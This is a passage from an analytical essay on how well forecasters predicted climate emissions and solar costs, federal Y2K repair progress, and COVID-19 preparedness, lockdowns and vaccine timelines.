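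Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022), in *Plausible 2005–2050 emissions scenarios project between 2 °C and 3 °C*, looked for published scenarios whose emissions growth stayed close to the observed record up to 2020 and to the IEA's projection from then until 2050. Of 1,164 scenarios, 35 stayed within 0.1 percentage points a year of these rates and 104 within 0.3. All of those for which they had temperatures led to between 2 and 3°C of warming by 2100, with a median of 2.2°C. None of the scenarios based on 8.5 watts per square metre came close to meeting the criteria.

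This was a sensible way to discard scenarios that had already gone wrong, but it depended on another forecast. When the researchers required a match only with past emissions, a few scenarios above 3°C survived. They were open about this, and they noted that the IEA had repeatedly revised its own projections downwards, partly because renewable energy had grown faster than it expected. In 2020 the IEA dropped the scenario in which governments adopt no further climate policies, on the grounds that such a future was implausible. (It brought the scenario back in 2025.)

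### Solar power and batteries

The IEA repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016. The agency raised its projections year after year, but for a long time it kept projecting that annual installations would level off almost immediately.

Part of this was the familiar problem with baselines. The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would keep to existing policies, but they introduced many new ones. Forecasters also misjudged costs. In 2022 Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, from the kind of models that the IPCC relies on. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. The actual rate was about 15 per cent, which over ten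 years cuts the cost by 80 per cent, compared with 23 per cent at the average projected rate. Since every projection was too low, bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

Battery packs for electric cars also became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2010 and the early 2020s, faster than most analysts had expected. Way's group showed that simply extending the past trend, in which costs fell by a fairly steady percentage each time total production doubled, would have given better forecasts for both technologies. Most modellers instead assumed that progress would soon slow, and some built minimum costs into their models that solar panels later undercut.

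It is hard to say how much of this counts as an institutional response to climate change. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, and national and local governments in China helped manufacturers build enormous factories. Those subsidies created the demand and production that brought costs down. German politicians explicitly aimed to protect the climate, but Chinese officials also wanted jobs, exports and less dependence on imported fuel. Once solar power became cheaper than coal in much of the world, companies built it without regard to the climate.

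A forecaster could therefore be right that governments wouldn't agree on binding limits and still overestimate emissions. As with CFCs, early government action made the later response cheaper, so forecasters who assumed the cost of acting was fixed underestimated that response. But companies replaced CFCs almost completely within a decade, while solar and wind power have so far mostly met additional demand for energy, and fossil fuel emissions are still rising.

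### Expectations in 2026

Every year the UN Environment Programme compares what governments have promised with what their own climate goals would require. Its latest assessment, published on 21 October 2026 and reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), concludes that the world can no longer keep warming to 1.5°C, even allowing for a small, temporary overshoot. Governments adopted that limit as an aspiration in Paris. On the best remaining path, warming would peak at 1.7 or 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100, but emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. Current pledges, if governments carried them out in full, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent.

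Global greenhouse gas emissions were the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about the same as in 2024. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year after that. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

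The UN's projections of warming this century have fallen since the Paris Agreement, but not steadily:

| Year of UN report | If current policies continue | If countries carry out their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The first two rows come from UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and the last from Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). Part of the improvement between 2024 and 2025 came from a change in method. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the corresponding projections were 3 to 3.5°C, according to a UN statement printed in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*.

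As predictions, the 2015 current-policies projection would therefore have been somewhat too pessimistic, since governments and technology have since taken between 0.2 and 0.7°C off it, and the 1.5°C goal would have been much too optimistic. According to the UN's assessment, climate policies have had real effects on emissions, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than people predicted ten years ago. A separate UN study, described in UNEP's *New report highlights five reasons for hope in the climate fight* (2026), suggests that several clean technologies may be close to spreading without further help, though this is not guaranteed.

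Climate scientists are more pessimistic than the trend in those projections would suggest. In 2021, *Nature* contacted 233 scientists who had helped write the IPCC's report on physical science. Six in ten of the 92 who replied expected at least 3°C of warming by 2100. The *Guardian* surveyed a broader group of senior IPCC authors in 2024. Of the 380 who replied, about 77 per cent expected at least 2.5°C, almost half expected at least 3°C, and only 6 per cent thought the world would stay within 1.5°C.

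These are dated, all-things-considered predictions, so future researchers will be able to score them. The typical answer in 2024 was a little under 3°C, very close to what the UN projected that year if governments added no new policies. The scientists who replied may have been more worried than those who didn't, and expertise on the atmosphere doesn't make them experts on politics. Their pessimism about 1.5°C has already proved right. Their implied forecast that policy will hardly improve before 2100 would have been too pessimistic over the past ten years, but it fits the past twelve months, when the projection under current policies didn't change.

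## The Year 2000 computer problem: repairs forecast by extending the current pace

Most forecasts about the Year 2000 problem could be checked on a single night, and some were unusually precise. Starting in late 1997, US Congressman Stephen Horn projected when federal agencies would finish repairing their most important computer systems, and the agencies reported their progress every three months. His projections were far too pessimistic. It is much harder to say whether the repairs prevented a disaster.

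### A fault with a fixed date

In the 1960s, programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1966 became "66". The year 2000 would be "00", which a program could treat as 1900. In 1999, a pension program calculating the age of someone born in 1940 would subtract 40 from 99 and get 59. A year later, it would subtract 40 from 0 and get −40. The program might then stop, reject the record or continue with the wrong figure.

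Programmers could expand every year to four digits or use a shortcut called windowing, in which the program treats 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s. Either way, they had to find all the dates in programs that were often more than twenty years old and badly documented. Organisations that exchanged data also had to agree on a format, and federal agencies had almost half a million such exchanges.

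Some programs failed before 2000 because they had to process later dates. *The Year 2000 Problem* (1998), in which the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight collected two years of Horn's hearings and statements, gives an example from the Defense Logistics Agency. The agency had a three-year contract starting in January 1997, and its computer read the end date as 1 January 1900 and produced a notice that the contract was 97 years overdue. For most programs, the deadline was 1 January 2000, and Horn pointed out that the president couldn't postpone the millennium by order. By contrast, governments have often postponed climate targets.

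### Horn's report cards

Horn was a California Republican and former professor who chaired the House subcommittee on government management. From May 1997 the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), required the 24 largest agencies to report each quarter how many of their *mission-critical* systems were compliant. Mission-critical systems were those essential to an important function, and compliant ones were ready for 2000 and in use. Horn's staff graded the agencies from A to F. They also worked out how fast each one was moving and assumed that it would continue at the same pace. In December 1997 this gave some startling completion dates:

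| Department | Horn's projected completion | Completion reported by the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 2019 | By 31 March 1999 |
| Energy | 2019 | By December 1999 |
| Defense | 2012 | All but six systems by 14 December 1999 |
| Transportation | 2010 | By December 1999 |
| Treasury | 2004 | By December 1999 |

In March 1998 Horn made his first forecast for the whole government. He announced that, at the current rate of progress, only 63 per cent of almost 8,000 mission-critical systems would be ready on 1 January 2000. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), issued on 14 December, listed 6,167 systems as ready and eight as not ready. Six of the eight belonged to the Defense Department and two to the Justice Department, and most did administrative work.

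Extending the current pace is simple arithmetic:

projected share = share ready now + (gain in the latest quarter × quarters left)

Applied to the government as a whole, this gives a very different answer from Horn's. Joel Willemssen of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the full series of agency totals. The share of systems ready rose from 27 per cent in November 1997 to 35 per cent in February 1998, Willemssen (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, told the House committee. With seven and a half quarters left, the projection for 1 January 2000 is 35 + 8 × 7.5, or 95 per cent. The same calculation for Horn's later forecasts gives these results:

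| Latest data | Date forecast | Horn's projection | Line through the government totals | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1998 | 1 January 2000 | 63% | 95% | 99.9% |
| May 1998 | 31 March 1999 | 62% | 58% | 92% |
| August 1998 | 31 March 1999 | 66% | 75% | 92% |
| November 1998 | 31 March 1999 | A little over two-thirds | 78% | 92% |

The reported result for January 2000 is the count from two weeks earlier. Horn's figures were usually lower than the line, probably because his staff projected each agency separately, so fast progress at one agency didn't raise the forecast for slower ones. Both methods were too pessimistic every time.

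Projections for individual departments were also unstable. In six months, the Defense Department's projected finish moved from 2012 to about the start of 2002. Government Executive (1998), a magazine for federal managers, reported that Horn projected in March 1998 that the Department of Veterans Affairs would finish 100 per cent of its repairs by the deadline, and in June that it would finish 64 per cent. He may have lowered the figure partly because he had switched to an earlier deadline, which the department met in full.

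Most of Horn's numbers were conditional warnings, since he said they assumed the current rate of progress. He also had a reason to make them alarming, because he wanted the grades to get senior officials' attention. He was a Republican grading a Democratic administration, and the committee's Democratic staff took no part in the grading. But in March 1998 he dropped the condition and predicted, wrongly, that a large number of federal systems "simply will not be prepared" for the date change. The full committee repeated this almost word for word in October, and its Democrats endorsed the committee's findings.

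Even a straight-line projection gave little support to the October prediction. The share of systems ready had risen by ten points over the summer, to 50 per cent in August. At that pace the government would have finished in mid-November 1999, six weeks before the year 2000. The committee was alarmed mainly because a third of the systems looked likely to miss the March deadline. The Office of Management and Budget had set that deadline only in late 1997, when it moved the target up from November 1999, explaining that this would leave more time for testing.

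### Why the straight line failed

Horn based his projections mainly on the systems that had completed every stage of repair, so he gave little credit for the large amount of work already under way. If an office starts repairing a hundred systems at once, and each needs a year's work, it will have finished none after eleven months. Extending its pace at that point would imply that it will never finish. Federal agencies were in a similar but less extreme position. In August 1998, OMB reported that they had rewritten 71 per cent of the systems under repair, tested 44 per cent and put 37 per cent back into use.

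The agencies planned to speed up their repairs, and many scheduled a large number of systems for completion in the last month before their deadline, usually March 1999. The budget office found this troubling because computer projects tend to run late. Horn agreed, and asked when anyone had last heard of the government installing a new computer system on schedule. One witness told his subcommittee that about 80 per cent of computer projects costing over $5 million fail.

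This was a sensible reference class, but Year 2000 repairs differed from ordinary computer projects in two ways. Managers couldn't move the date, so they reduced the amount of work by retiring systems, using windowing or deciding that a system wasn't critical. They also came under more pressure and got more money as the date approached. In August 1998 the defense secretary threatened to withhold technology funds from parts of his department that made too little progress, and that autumn Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Lee (1999), in *Statement of Deidre A. Lee*, credited the emergency fund with much of the recent improvement. Lee was a budget official asking senators not to cut the fund, so she had a reason to credit it, but the timing fits. The share of systems ready rose by 11 percentage points in the quarter to November 1998, 18 in the next quarter and another 13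 in the six weeks before the March deadline.

The slowest departments sped up most abruptly. In February 1999 Horn gave the State and Transportation departments an F. Between March and April, the share of systems ready rose from 61 to 100 per cent at State and from 53 to 92 per cent at Transportation, according to Nextgov's *Four at-risk agencies make Y2K progress* (1999).

Then the pace dropped again. Government Executive's *Horn* (1999) quotes Horn complaining in September 1999 that progress had slowed to "a snail's pace". The Defense Department had gone from 88 per cent finished in May to 89 per cent in August. At that rate it would have finished in the middle of 2002, but by mid-December it had only six systems left. Agencies hurried before each deadline and slowed down after it, so a forecast that extended the current pace depended heavily on which three months the forecaster measured.

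Horn's grades may have helped speed up the repairs, which would have made his forecasts less accurate. Nobody can separate the grades' influence from that of the budget office, the auditors, the funding and the approaching deadline.

### The officials who expected to finish

Jack Gribben, a spokesman for the White House's Year 2000 council, objected to Horn's method at the time. He told Nextgov's *Feds get a D for Y2K progress* (1998) that the grades rested on estimates of the future rather than on where agencies stood, and that the vast majority of systems would be ready. Other officials agreed with him:

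- In July 1997 Sally Katzen of the budget office told Congress that the Year 2000 problem would be "a non-event".
- In January 1998 Anthony Valletta, a senior technology official at the Defense Department, said that he expected his department to solve its problems on time, according to Route Fifty's *DOD is behind schedule in key date code size-up* (1998).
- In March 1999 Edward DeSeve of the budget office was confident that over 90 per cent of systems would meet that month's deadline, as Nextgov's *OMB report* (1999) records. The figure was 92 per cent.

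These officials forecast the response much better than Horn did, but they deserve only partial credit, because officials responsible for repairs usually say the work is going well, even when it is going badly. DeSeve gave a number that could have been proved wrong, but only weeks in advance. Officials were less sure outside their prepared statements. John Koskinen, who ran the White House council, agreed at a hearing in March 1998 that agencies would not finish every mission-critical system in time.

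Katzen correctly predicted the outcome but badly underestimated the effort. She expected the repairs to cost $2.8 billion, and they cost three times as much. If the agencies had kept to the programme she described, Horn might well have been right.

### What agencies counted as compliant

Agencies decided for themselves which systems were mission-critical, which makes the figure of 99.9 per cent less impressive. They listed 8,589 such systems in November 1997 and only 6,175 two years later. The Defense Department cut its list from 3,695 to 2,915 between August 1997 and February 1998. Government Executive (1998) reported that the department had reclassified the 780 systems without repairing them, and one of Horn's staff called such changes "a bit suspicious".

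In the worst case, where every system that disappeared from the lists after November 1997 was still unready, 6,167 of the 8,589 systems, or 72 per cent, were ready in December 1999. That is still above Horn's 63 per cent. The true figure was almost certainly much higher. Agencies had planned to retire 381 of the systems, and by December 1999 they reported that they had also finished over 97 per cent of their non-critical systems.

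A more serious weakness is that agencies reported their own progress. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 systems run by outside Medicare contractors were compliant at the end of 1998. Independent checkers then found that none of the 54 was ready, according to Willemssen. Most agencies hired such checkers, which gave some protection, but the checkers hadn't yet checked every system that agencies reported as compliant.

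A public service can also fail even when each of its computers works. Medicare, for example, depended on hospitals, insurers and banks as well as federal systems. Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999) reported that in June 1999 Horn found only two of 43 important programmes fully ready. By mid-December the budget office counted 30 as tested and ready. Most of the others depended on state governments, a few of which hadn't finished.

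The compliance figures are good evidence that agencies responded and roughly when, but they don't measure how many systems would have failed without repair, or how badly. A compliant system could also still fail. On the night of the rollover to 2000, the Defense Department lost the ability to process data from some of its spy satellites for several hours.

### Forecasts of cost

In 1996 the consultancy Gartner Group estimated that Year 2000 repairs would cost up to $600 billion worldwide, with half of that in the United States and $30 billion for the federal government. Gartner sold advice to companies that were deciding how much to spend, so it stood to gain from their concern. The budget office, which had to find the money, first estimated the federal cost at $2.3 billion in February 1997. It raised its estimate to $3.9 billion that November, to $5.4 billion in August 1998 and finally to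 $8.38 billion. Compared with that final figure, Gartner's federal estimate was too high by a factor of 3.6, and the budget office's first estimate was too low by the same factor.

Horn's forecast was the closest. He argued in 1998 that the government should prepare for costs above $10 billion, about a fifth more than the final figure. The comparison is a little unfair to Gartner, because the budget office left out upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of states' costs. But Gartner also seems to have overestimated the national cost, which the US Commerce Department put at about $100 billion in November 1999, a third of Gartner's figure.

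### Forecasts of failure

The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps, medical devices and power stations. Ann Coffou of Giga, another technology research firm, told Horn's subcommittee that between 2 and 5 per cent of all chips had the date problem. With 25 billion chips in use, between 500 million and 1.25 billion would be faulty. Horn later said that as many as 50 million chips depended on date calculations. The committee printed both estimates, although they can't both be right, because only chips that use dates can have the date problem.

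Many of the witnesses had something to sell. David Hall, an engineer at CARA who advised cities on embedded chips, said there was too little time to test them all. Michael Hyatt had written a book on how to survive the coming chaos. A lawyer predicted a "litigation catastrophe". But people who played down the danger also had interests. Gary Shapiro, who expected few problems with household electronics, represented the companies that made them.

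Test results were better evidence than either side's assurances. In August 1998 Eric Schmitt of Texas Utilities told the subcommittee that his company had tested a number of systems and found that the date fault affected the operation of very few. This was early evidence from an electricity company, the kind of business people worried about most. The committee included his testimony but still concluded that the number of chips would overwhelm repair efforts. In the end, chips caused few serious problems anywhere.

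Edward Yardeni, chief economist at the investment bank Deutsche Morgan Grenfell, made the best-known economic forecast. In 1998 he put the chance of a global recession caused by Year 2000 failures at 70 per cent. The world economy grew by more than 4 per cent in 2000, and the United States recession of 2001 was unrelated to computer dates. Under the squared-error rule used above for the bets on the climate bill, Yardeni's forecast scores 0.49, about twice the error of a 50 per cent forecast. He was forecasting both the fault and the repairs, so the error doesn't show which he misjudged.

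Official warnings about other countries are easier to judge. In July 1999 the State Department's inspector general told senators that about half of 161 countries faced a medium or high risk of failures in telecommunications, energy or transport. Gartner expected roughly two-thirds of companies in the least prepared countries to lose at least one critical system, compared with about 15 per cent in the best prepared. Because of the danger, the State Department let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. These forecasts implied that January 2000 would go much worse in Russia than in the United States, but it didn't.

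### Were the repairs needed?

Sceptics regard that result as the best evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in a 2005 article that countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the English-speaking countries and had no more trouble. He noted that many American schools hadn't finished their repairs by the autumn of 1999, and more than a million small American businesses had made none, but few of them reported serious failures. He also pointed out that many problems should have appeared before 2000, when companies began financial years ending in 2000, but few did. Quiggin thought many organisations could have waited for systems to fail and then fixed them.

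The US Senate's special committee on the problem disagreed, concluding in its final report, *Crisis Averted*, published on 29 February 2000, that the effort had been justified. It argued that less prepared countries generally depended less on computers, and that countries that started late could learn from those that had started early. The committee was judging its own advice, since it had spent almost two years urging people to make repairs. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, has since defended the repairs, arguing that engineers found and corrected many serious faults. He was also defending his own work, since he had worked on Year 2000 repairs as a consultant at Deloitte.

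Tests showed that the faults were real. On an oil rig in the North Sea, a test by Phillips Petroleum disabled the system that detects poisonous hydrogen sulphide. When Chrysler set the clocks forward at a car plant in 1997, the security system failed and people couldn't leave the building. In 1993 a similar exercise at NORAD, the military command that watches for missile attacks on North America, blacked out the whole system. These examples show that at least some organisations would have had dangerous failures if they had done nothing. They don't show how common such faults were, because Horn's committee chose them for being alarming.

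Comparisons between countries are also imperfect. They understate what the repairs achieved, because unprepared countries benefited from repairs made elsewhere. Offices all over the world ran operating systems, databases and accounting packages from a small number of companies, which repaired their products for every customer. An Italian firm that had never heard of the problem could receive the repair in a routine update. The earlier comparison of two Japanese nuclear plants doesn't have this flaw, because Fukushima didn't benefit from Onagawa's preparations.

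This reply works well for packaged software, but it doesn't explain why power stations and telephone networks kept running in countries where engineers had checked few embedded chips. It also explains little about the old, custom-written programs on large central computers where people first noticed the problem, because no supplier could send out a standard repair for those. Such programs were common in American banks, tax offices and benefits agencies, which worked hardest to fix them. Poorer countries had fewer of them, and schools and small firms had hardly any. Too few large, old systems went unrepaired to show what would have happened without the repairs.

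The few faults that people missed suggest that harm could be easy to overlook. At a hospital in Sheffield, England, a program that calculated the risk of Down's syndrome began to get mothers' ages wrong in January 2000, and staff didn't discover the error until May. More than 150 women received the wrong result. Four babies with Down's syndrome were born to women the hospital had told were at low risk, and two women ended pregnancies after being told that the risk was high. A count of systems that crashed on 1 January would not include this program. Quiggin's policy of waiting for a failure is reasonable when a failure is obvious and easy to correct, as with a cash register that prints the wrong year, but it would have done little for the women in Sheffield.

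Forecasters therefore misjudged both the response and the danger. Horn and his committee underestimated how many federal systems agencies would repair and how soon, even on the harshest reading of the compliance figures. Those who predicted widespread failures of embedded chips and collapsing infrastructure abroad mostly overestimated the danger, since few failures occurred even where people had done little to prepare. We can't say how much harm the repairs to large custom systems prevented. It was probably considerable for payments and benefits, where a wrong date could stop a cheque, but we infer this from how the programs worked, not from observed results. The record of federal repairs supports Schubert's use of the Year 2000 problem as an example of sleepwalk bias, but the predictions of blackouts and recession support it much less, because many of those disasters would probably not have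 happened even without repairs.

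## COVID-19: preparedness rankings, lockdowns and vaccines

Epidemiologists had expected a serious pandemic for decades but, unlike programmers preparing for the Year 2000 fault, they couldn't give a date, so governments made general preparations. In October 2019, three organisations published a ranking of how well each government had prepared. Doctors in Wuhan, China, saw the first COVID-19 patients about two months later. The ranking poorly predicted which governments would contain the virus. Planners had also underestimated how far governments would restrict daily life, and most forecasters expected a vaccine to take longer than it did.

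### The Global Health Security Index

The ranking was the Global Health Security Index, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (an American non-profit), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. According to *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020), a panel of 21 experts from 13 countries chose 85 sub-indicators and grouped them into 34 indicators and six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating the sick and protecting health workers, following international norms, and the country's general vulnerability. The panel gave each of 195 countries a score from 0 to 100.

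The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The United States also led four of the six categories, and Britain led in rapid response. But the average score was only about 40, and the index's publishers concluded that no country was fully prepared.

They were measuring capacities, such as laboratories and emergency plans, so the index contains at most an implied forecast that countries with high scores would do better than countries with low ones. Some politicians certainly read it that way. On 26 February 2020 President Trump held up a chart of the ranking at a press conference to show that the United States was the best-prepared country in the world. Eleven weeks later the figures for six rich countries looked like this:

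| Country | Rank in the index | Score | COVID-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 260 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 75.6 | 326 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 5 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 52 | 47.9 | 5 |

Abbey and his colleagues ranked 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on cases per million, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. The rank correlation between this ranking and the index's, which would be 1 if the two were in the same order and −1 if one were the reverse of the other, was −0.41. Countries with higher index scores therefore tended to do worse.

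The recovery figures were unreliable. Britain's and the Netherlands' were below 1 per cent, because neither government kept a proper count, and New Zealand's was an impossible 124 per cent. Leaving these figures out makes little difference to the result. Ranking the same countries by deaths per million alone gives a correlation of −0.40.

The date at which deaths are counted matters much more. By mid-May 2020 the virus had hit western Europe and New York hard but had barely spread in much of central and eastern Europe, where it killed a great many people the following winter. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain for longer. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates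 (−0.55).

Most of the published tests nevertheless concluded that the index had failed, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*. Many of them used official death counts, which make countries look worse if they count their dead properly or have many old people, who were far more likely to die if infected. Rich countries tend to have good statistics, old populations and high scores on the index.

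The largest test to correct for this was *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*Lancet*, 2022), in which Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues studied 177 countries up to 30 September 2021. They estimated how many people in each country had caught the virus and what share of those had died, including deaths that governments hadn't reported. They then adjusted infection rates for factors governments can't easily change, such as altitude and season, and fatality rates for age, obesity and other influences. Age alone explained 47 per cent of the variation in fatality rates. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor any other preparedness index had a meaningful association with the adjusted infection or fatality rates.

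A year later, Jorge Ledesma, Jennifer Nuzzo and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They compared index scores with age-adjusted excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times) in 183 countries during 2020 and 2021, and found that countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. Nuzzo had helped lead the work on the index, so she was evaluating her own work, but excess deaths are the right measure and the age adjustment is standard. The two findings may differ partly because Bollyky's group also adjusted for national income. If rich countries are better prepared partly because they are rich, that adjustment removes some of the effect of preparedness.

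The index therefore probably had some value as a forecast for the world as a whole, but it was a poor guide to which rich countries would do best in 2020. Bollyky and colleagues found that trust was a better guide, with lower infection rates where people trusted their government and, especially, each other. If that relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, with a wide margin of error. The index measured what governments could do, but a forecaster also needed to know whether leaders would act in time and whether the public would cooperate.

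### Plans without lockdowns

Nearly all the pandemic plans that governments had written before 2020 were for influenza. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on slowing a flu pandemic without drugs or vaccines. The measures it didn't recommend in any circumstances included border closures, contact tracing, quarantine for people exposed to the virus and screening of travellers. The guidance reserved workplace closures for extraordinarily severe pandemics and didn't discuss ordering a whole population to stay at home.

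Guidance describes what governments should do, so it is only indirect evidence of what its writers expected governments to do. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy is better evidence because it set out the government's own intentions. The government had no plans to close the borders, since modelling suggested that stopping 90 per cent of air travel would delay the peak by only a week or two, and stopping 99.9 per cent might delay it by two months. Its working presumption was that it would not restrict public gatherings either. Officials would ask people with symptoms to stay at home.

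The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report, in July 2024, that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had planned mainly to cope with the deaths from a flu that nobody could stop, and had given little thought to preventing the spread. In its public risk register of 2017, it had assumed that a new disease other than flu could make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the inquiry that scientists and officials had improvised lockdown, with no existing guidelines on when to use it.

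The Chinese government closed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, on 23 January 2020. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said that nobody had tried this before as a public health measure and that it was too early to tell whether it would work. Neil Ferguson, who led the pandemic modelling team at Imperial College London, recalled at the end of 2020 that he and his colleagues had thought a European government couldn't get away with it, until Italy did it in March. His recollection is weak evidence, but it is more credible because it doesn't flatter him and it agrees with the written plans.

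By early April 2020, governments had ordered or urged about half the world's people to stay at home, and more than nine in ten people lived in countries that had restricted travel from abroad. Planners had greatly underestimated how strict the response would be, perhaps the largest such error in the five cases.

Forecasters did not underestimate the speed of the response. The inquiry's second report, in November 2025, called the British response too little, too late, and described February 2020 as a lost month. It estimated that if the national lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave, a reduction of nearly half. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model and people had already begun staying at home before the order. The inquiry also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have made a full lockdown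 unnecessary. If so, the delay caused part of the strictness that surprised forecasters.

Forecasts of what lockdowns would achieve are harder to score because researchers disagree about their effect. In June 2020 a team that included Ferguson estimated that restrictions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by early May. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke later reviewed studies that compared stricter with less strict places, and estimated that lockdowns reduced deaths in the spring of 2020 by about 3 per cent. Much of the gap arises because the first team credited government measures with the whole slowdown in infections, including any caution people would have shown anyway, while the economists counted only what compulsory measures added. The economists also included studies of very mixed quality. Neither estimate is a safe basis for judging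 forecasts.

Border closures are a clearer case, at least for islands. Britain's planners were probably right that travel restrictions only delay an epidemic. They assumed the delay was worth little because the epidemic would still arrive, partly because they didn't foresee that most adults could be vaccinated first. New Zealand's government closed the border in March 2020, eliminated the virus inside the country and kept most of it out until it had vaccinated most adults, so the delay saved thousands of lives.

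### Forecasts from the first months

On 16 March 2020 Ferguson's team projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and nobody changed their behaviour, a case the team's report described as unlikely. Critics later cited this warning as a failed prediction, although the conditions it assumed never occurred.

For *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed 41 modellers of infectious disease between February and May 2020, about 19 of whom answered in a typical week. The modellers made all-things-considered predictions. In five of the surveys, they estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. Their combined estimates ranged from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, and the reported number was 336,802. But their uncertainty ranges always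 included the reported number, and on 16 March, when the country had recorded fewer than a hundred deaths, they gave a 45 per cent chance of more than 250,000 by the end of the year.

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter put similar questions to 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in Britain (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, 2021). The experts did better than the public but still substantially underestimated the pandemic. Both groups of experts answered around the time governments imposed the strictest measures in living memory. They may have expected governments to keep infections low for longer than they did, or they may have underestimated the virus itself. We can't tell which from a forecast of total deaths.

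Questions about the restrictions themselves would have been more useful, but few people asked them early enough. The company Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people it has selected for their accurate records. Between March 2020 and August 2021, it asked them more than 40 COVID-19 questions that it could score. The questions dealt with cases and deaths, American economic aid, vaccines and treatments, and the return to normal life. None of these topics covers whether governments would impose lockdowns.

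The superforecasters forecast the return to normal life well. Good Judgment's *COVID-19* (2022) scores nine of these questions on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2, and eight of them scored below 0.2. (The scale adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so a 50 per cent forecast on a yes-or-no question gets 0.5, twice what it would get under the rule used earlier for the climate bill.) From late April 2020, the forecasters consistently favoured the right period for New York City's schools to reopen and for professional baseball or American football to resume. They reasoned that the leagues had a lot of money at stake. As late as June, some sports journalists doubted there would be a baseball season at all.

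Their worst result, 0.298, was on when German football would readmit spectators. They had settled on the right answer by July, but changed their minds in August after Chancellor Angela Merkel ruled out an early return and health ministers agreed to keep the ban until at least the end of October. Clubs let in limited crowds in mid-September. Good Judgment chose the nine questions and scored its own forecasts, and several of the questions concerned commercial decisions more than policy. Still, the results suggest that good forecasters could predict a few months ahead when existing restrictions would end.

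Academic experts on human behaviour did much worse at predicting how society would change. In the spring of 2020, Cendri Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 behavioural and social scientists and 394 other Americans whether social and psychological measures would rise or fall. When checked against data from six months and a year later, the scientists' predictions were on average no better than chance, and those who claimed expertise on a topic did no better than the rest. In a companion project, Igor Grossmann and colleagues gave teams of social scientists past data on measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and prejudice, and asked them to forecast each month of the following year. The 86 teams in the first round were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a figure would stay near its historical average. Teams that had studied the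 topic before and used simple models did somewhat better.

These tournaments tested forecasts of attitudes and moods, so they don't show how well people can forecast laws or vaccines. They are relevant to one assumption planners had to make, about how the public would react. In March 2020, some British officials worried that people would tire of strict rules if they began too soon, but most people followed the rules for months.

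### When would there be a vaccine?

Officials gave the first timelines for a vaccine. On 11 February 2020 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the first one could be ready in 18 months. In early March Anthony Fauci, the American government's best-known infectious disease specialist, estimated that a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Ferguson's report assumed it would take 18 months or more.

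Many specialists doubted that a vaccine could be developed in 12 to 18 months. In August 2020 the review *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* called that timeline highly optimistic and pointed out that the rotavirus vaccine had taken 15 years. In an international survey from the same year, *Physicians’ Perspectives on COVID-19*, 23 per cent of doctors expected there would never be a useful vaccine, and 44 per cent thought one would take at least 12 months.

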